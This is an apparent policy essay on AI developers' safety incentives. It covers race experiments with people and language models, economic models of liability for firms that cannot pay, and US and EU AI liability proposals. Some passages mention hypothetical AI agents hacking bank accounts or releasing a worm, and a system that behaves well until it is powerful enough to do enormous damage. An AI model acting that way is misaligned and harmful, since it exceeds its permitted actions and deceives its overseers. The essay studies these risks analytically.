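The 10% group is the weakest part of the comparison. It started playing in November 2024, after the other groups had finished by the end of October. South Africans made up 69% of its analysed participants, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. More of its recruits also ran out of time before or outside the race (39 of 147, compared with 15 of 128 in the 60% group). The regressions adjust for nationality, but groups recruited months apart can differ in many other ways. The comparison between the 60% and 90% groups is more reliable because the researchers planned it in advance, although those two groups also played at different times.

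The stakes were small: the prize was £2, on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and a setback in an average race could cost at most about £2.40. People who readily risk a couple of pounds may still be very careful with a company. Larger sums would not necessarily improve their reasoning. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the stakes in several decision tasks were raised a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, people took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better. Those tasks tested for mistakes in reasoning, so they do not show whether people with a great deal to lose would choose to take fewer risks.

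An experiment on shared losses suggests that a high risk can change what people do even when the stakes are ordinary. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes groups of six in which each person received €40 and the group had ten rounds to collect €120 for a common fund. If a group failed, its members lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high. Only about half of the groups reached the target even when the risk was 90%.

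If everyone in the climate game paid a fair share of €20, each person kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk but only €4 at the highest, so groups had a strong reason to pay when the risk was high. Pairs in the race game had a similar incentive at 90% risk, since both would earn 59 by always playing Safe and only 6.8 by always playing Unsafe. But players in the climate game could not win the others' money by contributing slightly less than they did. In the race, the prize for being half a step ahead may have weakened the effect of risk. The games also differ in many other ways, including group size, subject matter and what a player has to give up, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

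Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition the same in all three groups and changed only the maximum risk. Their results therefore show that people in a race can remain careless even when their own risk of a setback is very high. We can't conclude that the race made them careless without knowing whether the same people would have been careful on their own. The researchers could have tested this by having some people play without a rival, or for a prize that didn't depend on finishing first.

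### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, chose it 17% and 54% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash ranged from 73% to 83%.

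Their responses to setback risk differed just as much. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the share of Unsafe choices at each level over the whole race. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races, and the last column repeats the figures for people from the second round onwards:

| Maximum setback risk | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | People |
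|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 56.4% |

The Gemini models played Unsafe less often each time the risk rose, which is consistent with deterrence, but even at 90% risk they chose it more than half the time. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level, so the size of the risk can't explain its caution. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp threshold, playing Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% risk and almost none at 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also mostly played Safe at 60% risk, where two copies that always play Safe earn 59 each, compared with 27 each if both always play Unsafe.

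Each model played against a copy of itself. When both sides tend to make the same choice in the same situation, a cautious model faces a cautious opponent and is never exposed to the consequences of a rival's shortcut. The results for Claude Opus 5 show that two copies can avoid a mutually ruinous race at a 60% setback risk, but not what either would do against a person or a Gemini model that opens with Unsafe.

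A model can match people's average and still behave quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two points of people's over the first five rounds, but its rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predictions of its choices, compared with 48% for people. For Claude Sonnet 5 the weight was 51%, close to the figure for people, although it was Unsafe less than half as often as they were. People also varied far more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's openings fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

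This lack of variety also appears in other games. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine openly available models with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas played on networks. Groups of models matched the overall course of human cooperation, but their members differed less from one another than people did. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners, whereas most of the small models tested cooperated about equally in both cases or more with changing partners. Using language models to forecast rival managers' behavior therefore looks unwise, even when the models' average is right.

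The models responded much more to a described attitude to risk than to the danger in the game. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues told them that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Unsafe play was between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. For GPT-5.4-nano the increase was 98.2 points, although its choices had differed by no more than about eight points between levels of setback risk. Among people, an attitude to risk measured before the race predicted practically nothing. This contrast isn't surprising, because a description in a prompt is an instruction, and a model is likely to follow it more closely than a person follows a disposition revealed by a choice between gambles. If a company lets a language model make such decisions, the wording of the instructions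 could matter more than the size of the possible loss.

It is uncertain whether the models understood what they stood to lose. Pham and colleagues tested this by asking 685 questions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it could work out the current state of the race from earlier moves in only 37% of cases, update that state after a new move in 22%, and calculate an expected payoff in 17%. A player that cannot do these things cannot compare the value of a shortcut with the risk it adds.

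The same small model played Safe in every round at all three levels of risk when the game was about technology. Because the model was poor at arithmetic, this is not evidence that the threat of a setback deterred it. When the same rules came with other stories, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time. Pham and colleagues also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story affected the model's play when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the rules were identical.

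None of this proves that the seven models were equally confused. Claude Opus 5 is far more capable than a small model from 2024, and its abrupt change between low and high risk at least looks like a response to the stakes. But the researchers did not give the seven models the same test of understanding. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check the wording of a game, the description of the player and the format in which a model receives its past moves together, although earlier studies had linked such details to changes in play. The word "unsafe" is one such detail. A model trained to avoid unsafe behaviour may reject the option because of its name, in which case changing the setback risk would tell us little about what deters it.

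## Liability as a personal cost, and its limit

In the race game, a setback could take from players only what they had earned in that race. A real developer can lose more, because the people it harms can sue and collect from anything it owns. Liability can therefore deter even a firm that has not yet won anything. But victims cannot collect more than the firm has, and the worst accidents could do far more damage than any developer is worth.

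### The standard model of care

Economists who study accidents usually suppose that a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The firm minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where L is its own loss if the accident happens. Someone who counted everybody's losses would minimise x + p(x) × H, where H is the whole harm. Either would keep adding care until another dollar of it reduced the expected loss by less than a dollar. If L is smaller than H, the firm stops too early.

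The firm's own loss consists of what the accident costs it directly and what it expects to pay in damages:

L = d + q × min(D, V − d).

Here d is the direct loss, such as customers who leave, D is the damages the firm would owe, q is the chance that the victims can make it pay, and V is what the firm is worth to its owners. The formula takes the smaller of D and V − d because the firm can pay damages only from the value it has left after the direct loss. If a firm worth $800 billion loses $500 billion in value when its customers leave, lawsuits can cost its owners at most another $300 billion. If the direct loss alone would ruin the firm, liability adds nothing to the deterrent.

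Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A precaution therefore saves a strictly liable firm only part of its expected damages, because the firm still pays for accidents that happen anyway. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care avoids damages entirely.

If a firm can pay damages in full and is certain to have to pay them, both rules can lead it to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the court must also set due care at the right level, which it may do by comparing costs much as an economist would. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little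 compared with the lost cargo.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. The developer is strictly liable but is worth only $800 billion, so it can lose at most that much. The precaution therefore reduces its expected loss by at most 0.1% of $800 billion, or $0.8 billion, which is less than the $3 billion cost, so the developer skips it. Only a firm worth more than $3 trillion would take the precaution.

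Now suppose the same $3 billion would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution again prevents $5 billion of expected harm, but this time the firm can pay for the accident. It saves the full $5 billion, so it takes the precaution. If the victims have only a one-in-four chance of making the firm pay, it saves just $1.25 billion and skips the precaution again.

| Accident | Expected harm prevented | Firm's own saving | Does it spend the $3 billion? |
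|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion, more than the firm is worth | $5 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| $100 billion, certain to pay | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| $100 billion, one-in-four chance of paying | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | No |

The firm skips the precaution in two of these cases, but for different reasons. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* notes that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and proposes separating them. A court can make up for disappearing defendants by raising damages for those it catches. If one firm in four pays, damages of $400 billion for a $100 billion accident restore the full incentive, and a firm worth $800 billion can afford them. Multiplying the damages for the $5 trillion disaster would achieve nothing, because the firm cannot pay even the original sum.

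The two problems also combine. If the firm had only a 5% chance of having to pay for the $100 billion accident, the right award would be $2 trillion. The firm would treat this as $800 billion, so the precaution would save it only $2 billion on average, less than the $3 billion it costs. If the chance of paying is below 7.5%, no award can make the precaution worthwhile for this firm.

The chance that an AI developer will have to pay for harm may well be low. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose. Even if she does, she has to show how the developer's actions led to the model's behavior and how that led to her loss, and other companies may have modified the model or supplied it to the thief.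 If many people each suffer a small loss, few of them may think it worth suing.

### Shavell's analysis of firms that cannot pay

Someone is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court has awarded. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes how this affects care under strict liability and negligence. He starts from the premise that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Under strict liability, he finds, people or firms with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care. Under negligence, the poorest behave as they would under strict liability, but those with assets above a certain level take full due care. That level is lower than the harm they could cause.

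This is because due care removes the whole liability. In the $5 trillion example, a strictly liable firm worth $2 trillion saves $2 billion, or 0.1% of its value, by taking the precaution, which is less than the $3 billion cost. If a court would accept the precaution as due care, the same firm escapes the entire 0.2% risk of losing everything. Escaping that risk is worth $4 billion, so the firm takes the precaution. A firm worth $800 billion would escape an expected loss of only $1.6 billion, so it skips the precaution under either rule.

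Care usually comes in degrees. Suppose that every $1 billion spent on care halves the 0.2% chance of the $5 trillion disaster. A strictly liable firm that is sure to be sued and has no direct loss then minimises x + 0.002 × 2^(−x) × V, with all amounts in billions of dollars. Its best choice is

x = log₂(0.00139 × V),

or nothing if this is negative. The right amount of care for everyone together uses the full harm of 5,000 instead of V, which gives about $2.8 billion. Firms of different sizes would spend:

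| Value of the firm | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | none | none |
| $800 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $5 trillion | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |

Under strict liability, a firm worth $2 trillion spends about $1.5 billion on care and expects to pay about $1.4 billion in damages, a total of $2.9 billion. Under negligence, it can spend $2.8 billion on care and owe nothing, which is slightly cheaper. Meeting the negligence standard becomes the cheaper option once a firm is worth about $1.8 trillion. The $800 billion firm is below that threshold, so under either rule it leaves the chance of disaster at 0.18%, about six times what it would be with the right amount of care.

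A later paper with almost the same title, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses Shavell's ranking when care costs money. Shavell had treated care as effort that leaves a firm's assets intact. But if a firm pays for care in cash and would lose everything in an accident anyway, that cash is an extra loss only when there is no accident. This makes care a little cheaper for a firm that faces ruin under strict liability. The discount hardly matters for very rare disasters, since a 0.1% chance of ruin takes only $3 million off the expected cost of the $3 billion precaution.

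Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may go ahead with projects that do more harm than good. Shavell makes the same point about firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. In his example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, just because it can lose no more than its assets.

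The $5 trillion example shows how large the gap can be. The precaution costs $3 billion and leaves $5 billion of expected harm, so the project costs society $8 billion. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $10 billion. The project should therefore go ahead only if it brings at least $8 billion in benefits. A firm worth $800 billion that skips the precaution expects to lose $1.6 billion, so it builds any system that will earn it more than that.

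Shavell considers several remedies and finds none of them perfect. The government can bar firms with few assets from a dangerous activity, but this also excludes some firms that would have been worth having. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but its expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who were willing and able to pay the $100,000. His later article, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), repeats this warning and adds that requiring insurance improves care mainly when insurers can observe how much care is taken.

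Courts can also hold a parent company or shareholders liable for the firm they control. Otherwise, a large company could put its most dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets. If a subsidiary worth $50 billion belongs to a group worth $3 trillion, making the group liable multiplies the owners' maximum loss by 60. Even then, the group would only just find the $3 billion precaution worthwhile.

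Direct safety rules avoid the problem of small assets, since a regulator can order a precaution whatever the firm is worth. But the regulator has to know which precaution to order, and a firm that obeys does not pay for any harm that still occurs. For AI, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, because damages can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that exceed what it is worth. They would keep liability as a stopgap until there are rules, and as a supplement afterwards.

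### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

A court cannot collect $5 trillion after a disaster, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts. To get around this limit, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts charge a developer in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. The developer would compensate the accident's victims and also pay punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, for the larger disaster it risked.

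Suppose that the developer worth $800 billion also has a 5% chance of a smaller accident that does $10 billion of damage, and that the $3 billion precaution would halve both risks. With ordinary damages, the precaution saves the firm $0.25 billion on the smaller accident and $0.8 billion on the disaster, so it refuses. The part of the disaster that it could never pay for is $4.2 trillion. At a probability of 0.2%, that is an expected harm of $8.4 billion. To collect this through an accident that happens 5% of the time, the court has to add

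$8.4 billion / 0.05 = $168 billion

to the $10 billion in compensation. The firm can pay this. The precaution now saves it 2.5% of $178 billion plus the same $0.8 billion, or $5.25 billion in all, which is exactly what the precaution saves everyone together. The firm takes it.

The proposal works only if the smaller accident is reasonably likely. If its probability were 1% instead of 5%, the court would have to add $840 billion, and the firm would again be unable to pay. If the disaster came without warning, for example from an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage, the court would have no earlier case in which to charge for it.

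Weil accepts this objection, conceding that his scheme would work poorly if warnings are rare or if AI company leaders expect them to be. He is not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks. Part of his answer is to require developers to carry liability insurance that grows with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or releasing it, so the developer would face a cost even before any accident.

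Another objection is that developers might prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose a $1 billion filter halved the smaller accidents but did nothing about the disaster. It would prevent only $0.25 billion of expected harm, but the firm would buy it because it would save about $4.5 billion in damages. Weil replies that a court should add punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accident would also make the disaster less likely. The firm would then owe little more than ordinary damages for an accident that such a filter could have prevented.

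This requires the court to judge which precautions would have reduced the risk of a disaster that never happened, and to estimate the probability of that disaster. If the probability is 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive part falls from $168 billion to $16.8 billion. Experts disagree about such probabilities by much more than a factor of ten, so two juries could reach very different awards for the same accident, and the firm would have to guess the award in advance.

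American law does not yet allow this kind of award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and according to Weil there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce it before the first accident, whereas judges must wait for a case, which may come too late if AI advances quickly.

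### Damages in a race

All of this assumes a firm with no rival. In the earlier example of a $100 million market, such a firm could repair a failed system for $15 million, so it would spend $2 million on tests to remove a 10% chance of failure only if it faced more than $5 million in damages. If it is racing an identical firm for the same market, skipping the tests saves $2 million and gains it half the market, worth $50 million, whether or not its rival tests. A 10% risk of failure outweighs this $52 million gain only if a failure costs more than $520 million. Damages would therefore have to exceed $505 million, about a hundred times as much as before.

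If the firm owns nothing except its hope of winning a $100 million market, it can't pay this. A racing firm is judgment-proof in practice whenever the damages needed to keep it careful are larger than what it owns, even if the harm isn't catastrophic.

Liability has one advantage over the setbacks in the race models, because damages can take money that the developer earned outside the race as well as its winnings. In those models, even a 90% chance of ruin did not make a developer careful if its rival was careless. In the race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, counted in totals and with a setback risk of 60%, taking precautions becomes the better reply to a careless rival once a setback also brings damages of about 3,400, a third of the prize. When the setback risk is 10%, the damages must be about 46,000. A developer alone in the same race would have been careful without any damages.

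Liability therefore deters some firms more than others. A large company with a profitable business outside the race might be able to pay four or five times the prize, while a start-up could not. If damages make the large company careful but leave the start-up as careless as before, the start-up wins the race. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a similar effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' reasons to be careful.

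A tort claim, a civil claim for harm, can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. If a developer discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to pay in ten years, $505 million in damages is worth $195 million to it today. The award would have to be about $1.3 billion to have the intended effect. But years of litigation are themselves expensive and unpleasant, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of them can make companies more careful.

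### The law in the United States

In late 2026, the general tort law of the 50 states still governs most liability for harm from AI in the United States. It requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. In the first, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts. In the third, a developer releases a model without adequate safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

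None of these cases would be easy to win. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and Weil stresses that not building the system does not count as one. Courts normally excuse harm that the defendant could not have foreseen. This may include misuse by criminals, though states may differ on that, as they do on the liability of gun manufacturers. Written standards can help victims, because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that this could give legal weight even to voluntary guidance, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

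Courts might hold AI developers strictly liable, but this is uncertain. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems the same way. But courts are reluctant to add to these activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. Product liability law is also partly strict, but courts have mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one.

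Criminal law leaves another gap. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, acts on its own. Drawing on a Bloomberg article, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil fears an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The developer may still be liable for negligence, but only if someone can prove that it was careless.

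The Trump administration nevertheless relies on liability instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was making creators "liable for what they build and generate". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants new liability laws, made a more modest prediction at a hearing that month. He thought companies might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop agents if they knew they would have to pay for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

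Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, anyone who knowingly runs an agent would also be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. The rule for developers is close to a negligence rule, since a developer who added reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

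The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to strict liability. As Stanciuc describes it, the act would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. In the care model, her draft would give developers a reason to take even precautions unknown to the courts, while the Hawley–Murphy bill would strengthen their reason to take the ones courts recognise. Neither approach can make a developer lose more than it is worth, although the criminal penalties in the Hawley–Murphy bill would not depend on the developer's wealth.

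Other proposals would apply product liability law. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn users, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would allow claims for both negligence and strict liability. If a developer and the company using its system both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly liable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that contracts could no longer waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

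That last provision matters because developers can try to pass the cost on. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract binds only the customer, so it would not by itself stop an injured stranger from suing the developer. But if the customer has agreed to bear the loss, the developer can expect to pay less and has less reason to be careful.

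The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would instead shield developers from some claims. If a professional such as a doctor or lawyer made an error while using an AI product, a developer that qualified for the bill's immunity could not be sued for it under state law. The text on congress.wiki makes exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside the professional use of the product. For errors the shield covers, q in the formula for the developer's own loss would be zero, so only the direct loss would deter the developer.

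In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The cap acts like a limit on the firm's worth, because the operator pays no damages for harm above it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI companies might accept strict documentation and certification in return for similar protection. This would replace part of the financial deterrent with inspection.

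Congress may also change how much state law applies to AI. The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would for three years override state laws on how developers build AI models. It would keep state rules on how people use AI, as well as general consumer protection and civil rights laws, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It would also require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face civil penalties, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state AI laws, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

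The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes new liability laws more likely. A week later they were already preparing bills on company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that deals with catastrophic risk, so that it would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

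### The law in the European Union

In early 2025, the European Union (EU) abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have been a liability law specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers, with extra ones for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Kierans and colleagues expect these categories to influence how European courts approach liability, but the Act mainly regulates companies rather than giving victims a way to claim compensation.

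Victims can instead use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, and a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as the 1985 version did.

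However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If an AI agent shut down a bank, the bank would have to sue under any contract it had with the developer or under national tort law.

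## Costs that depend on who is blamed and what the developer knew

A bank that loses money because of an AI agent may never have dealt with the agent's developer. Many companies build products on a model that someone else trained, so the company held responsible for harm to a customer often isn't the one that could have made the model safer. A developer may also escape blame by not finding out how dangerous its system is. Either way, the company that could have prevented a very expensive accident may pay little for it.

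### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give its model.
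2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over a fee for using the model.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Accidents cost the agencies money through fines and lost reputation. Tsoy assumes that the developer bears no liability and loses no reputation, because it is hard to hold a developer responsible when it does not fully control how its customers adapt and use the model. The developer still has a reason to spend on safety, since it can charge the agencies more for a safer model, which saves them money.

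Suppose that $6 million of extra safety training would save each of ten agencies $1 million. If the developer and each agency have equal bargaining power, they split each saving, and the developer's fees rise by $5 million in total. The developer therefore skips the training, even though it would have saved the agencies $10 million. The agencies would be willing to cover the remaining $1 million as a group, but each negotiates alone after the developer has made its decision, when it has no reason to reimburse money already spent. With thirteen agencies, fees would rise by $6.5 million and the developer would do the training, so a widely used model tends to get more safety training than one with few customers.

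Even when the developer spends more, the chatbots may not become safer. Suppose each agency finds it worthwhile to raise its chatbot to a safety level of 100. If the developer's training provides 40, the agency adds 60, and if the training provides 70, the agency adds only 30. The developer's work makes the chatbot safer only if it provides more than 100. A law that set a minimum for the developer would therefore save the agencies money, but it would improve safety only if the minimum were higher than the level the agencies would have reached anyway.

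Competition between the agencies works differently here than in a race, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, and there is no prize for finishing first. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But it also leaves each agency with fewer sales, which makes each safety improvement less valuable, so tougher competition can still lower overall safety.

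Tsoy finds that if the law moved some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, only the fees would change. A developer that expected to pay $1 million more in damages for an agency's accidents would charge that agency $1 million more, and the agency could afford it because its own damages would fall by the same amount. Adding liability on top of what the agencies already bear could raise or lower spending on safety. It makes each accident more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, and a smaller business gains less from preventing accidents.

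These results apply to ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, since Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. They also depend on the agencies knowing, before they agree on a fee, how much safety training the developer has done. If the agencies couldn't tell, they wouldn't pay extra for it, and the developer would have no reason to do it.

### Whether the developer or the operator should pay

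De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study what happens when customers can't see this investment. An expert, such as a surgeon deciding whether to operate, can buy advice from an AI system. The system's answer is correct unless it hallucinates, in which case the answer is no better than a coin flip. The expert can pay to check the answer, but checking catches only some hallucinations. Everyone knows how reliable the basic technology is, but only the developer knows how much it has spent on improving it.

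If the surgeon, as the system's operator, must pay for any harm, she checks its advice exactly when checking is worth the effort. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for errors and can't charge for an improvement that nobody sees. If the developer must pay, it invests in accuracy, but the surgeon risks only her reputation and may follow the advice without checking it.

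In the paper's numerical example, operating is worth 4 to the surgeon. There is a 30% chance that it would do 20 of harm to the patient and cost her another 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The formulas in the paper give the following results, where the joint gain is what the surgeon and the developer earn together after paying for harm, checks and investment:

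| Reliability of the basic technology | If the surgeon pays for harm | Joint gain | If the developer pays for harm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody uses the AI | 0 | Nobody uses the AI | 0 |
| 40% | She checks | 0.81 | Reliability rises to 55%, no checks | 0.60 |
| 80% | She checks | 2.04 | Reliability rises to 89%, no checks | 2.19 |
| 90% | She doesn't check | 2.36 | Reliability rises to 98%, no checks | 2.60 |

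Holding the surgeon liable is better while the technology is mediocre, because her checks catch many errors. Once the basic technology is about 65% reliable, the developer's investment is worth more than her checks. Above about 89%, she wouldn't check even if she were liable, so holding her liable has no advantage over holding the developer liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule can shift from operator liability to developer liability as AI improves.

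Who should be liable also depends on how dangerous the activity is. If the chance of harm in this example were below one in six, the surgeon would act on favourable advice without checking it, no matter who was liable. Making the developer pay would then always be better.

A surgeon with much more reputation to lose might check the AI's output even when the developer is liable. If the surgeon catches 80% of hallucinations, improving the system saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages, so the developer invests less in it. De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checking can therefore leave the AI less accurate than it should be.

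They also consider making the developer pay only if the operator has checked the advice. This encourages checking, but some operators would check only to shift the blame. Once the technology was good enough for operators to stop checking, the developer would owe nothing and stop investing. Splitting the damages is a compromise: the larger the developer's share, the more it invests and the less careful operators are.

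De Chiara and colleagues show that if customers could see how accurate the system was, making the operator pay would produce the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer could charge for its improvements. Tsoy's model describes a similar situation, but there the developer may still invest too little because it has to share the savings with its customers. The case for making developers liable for ordinary errors is therefore strongest when buyers can't judge a system's safety for themselves.

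A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringements. Customers don't have to inspect Microsoft's precautions if Microsoft will pay when those precautions fail. The contract mentioned earlier, which made business customers "solely responsible" for an AI's mistakes, offers them no such protection.

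Both models assume that whoever is liable can pay. If a serious accident would bankrupt a small travel agency, the developer can't lose much through its fees either, because the agency will pay extra only to avoid losses it would bear. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, which found that making manufacturers liable for whatever users can't pay may be desirable. For large accidents, users' inability to pay is a better reason to pursue the developer than anything in the models.

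### How lawsuits can discourage a developer from looking

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how safe its system is. But it has to investigate to find out, and Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can discourage it from doing so. Test results may help victims prove that the system caused their injuries. They may also show that the developer knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation.

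Suppose a developer has released a model that has a 20% chance of containing a flaw useful to criminals. If the flaw exists and nobody repairs it, it will cause $100 million of harm to other people. An investigation costs $0.5 million and is certain to find any flaw. A repair costs another $2.5 million and prevents 60% of the harm. The other 40% still occurs because some customers are slow to install the repair.

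If the developer doesn't investigate, victims of the flaw have a 10% chance of proving their case. If it does, its own records raise the chance to 50%, and the court doubles the damages because the developer knew about the flaw. The two choices compare as follows:

| | Doesn't investigate | Investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and expected repairs | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected harm to other people | $20 million | $8 million |
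| Victims' chance of proving their case | 10% | 50% |
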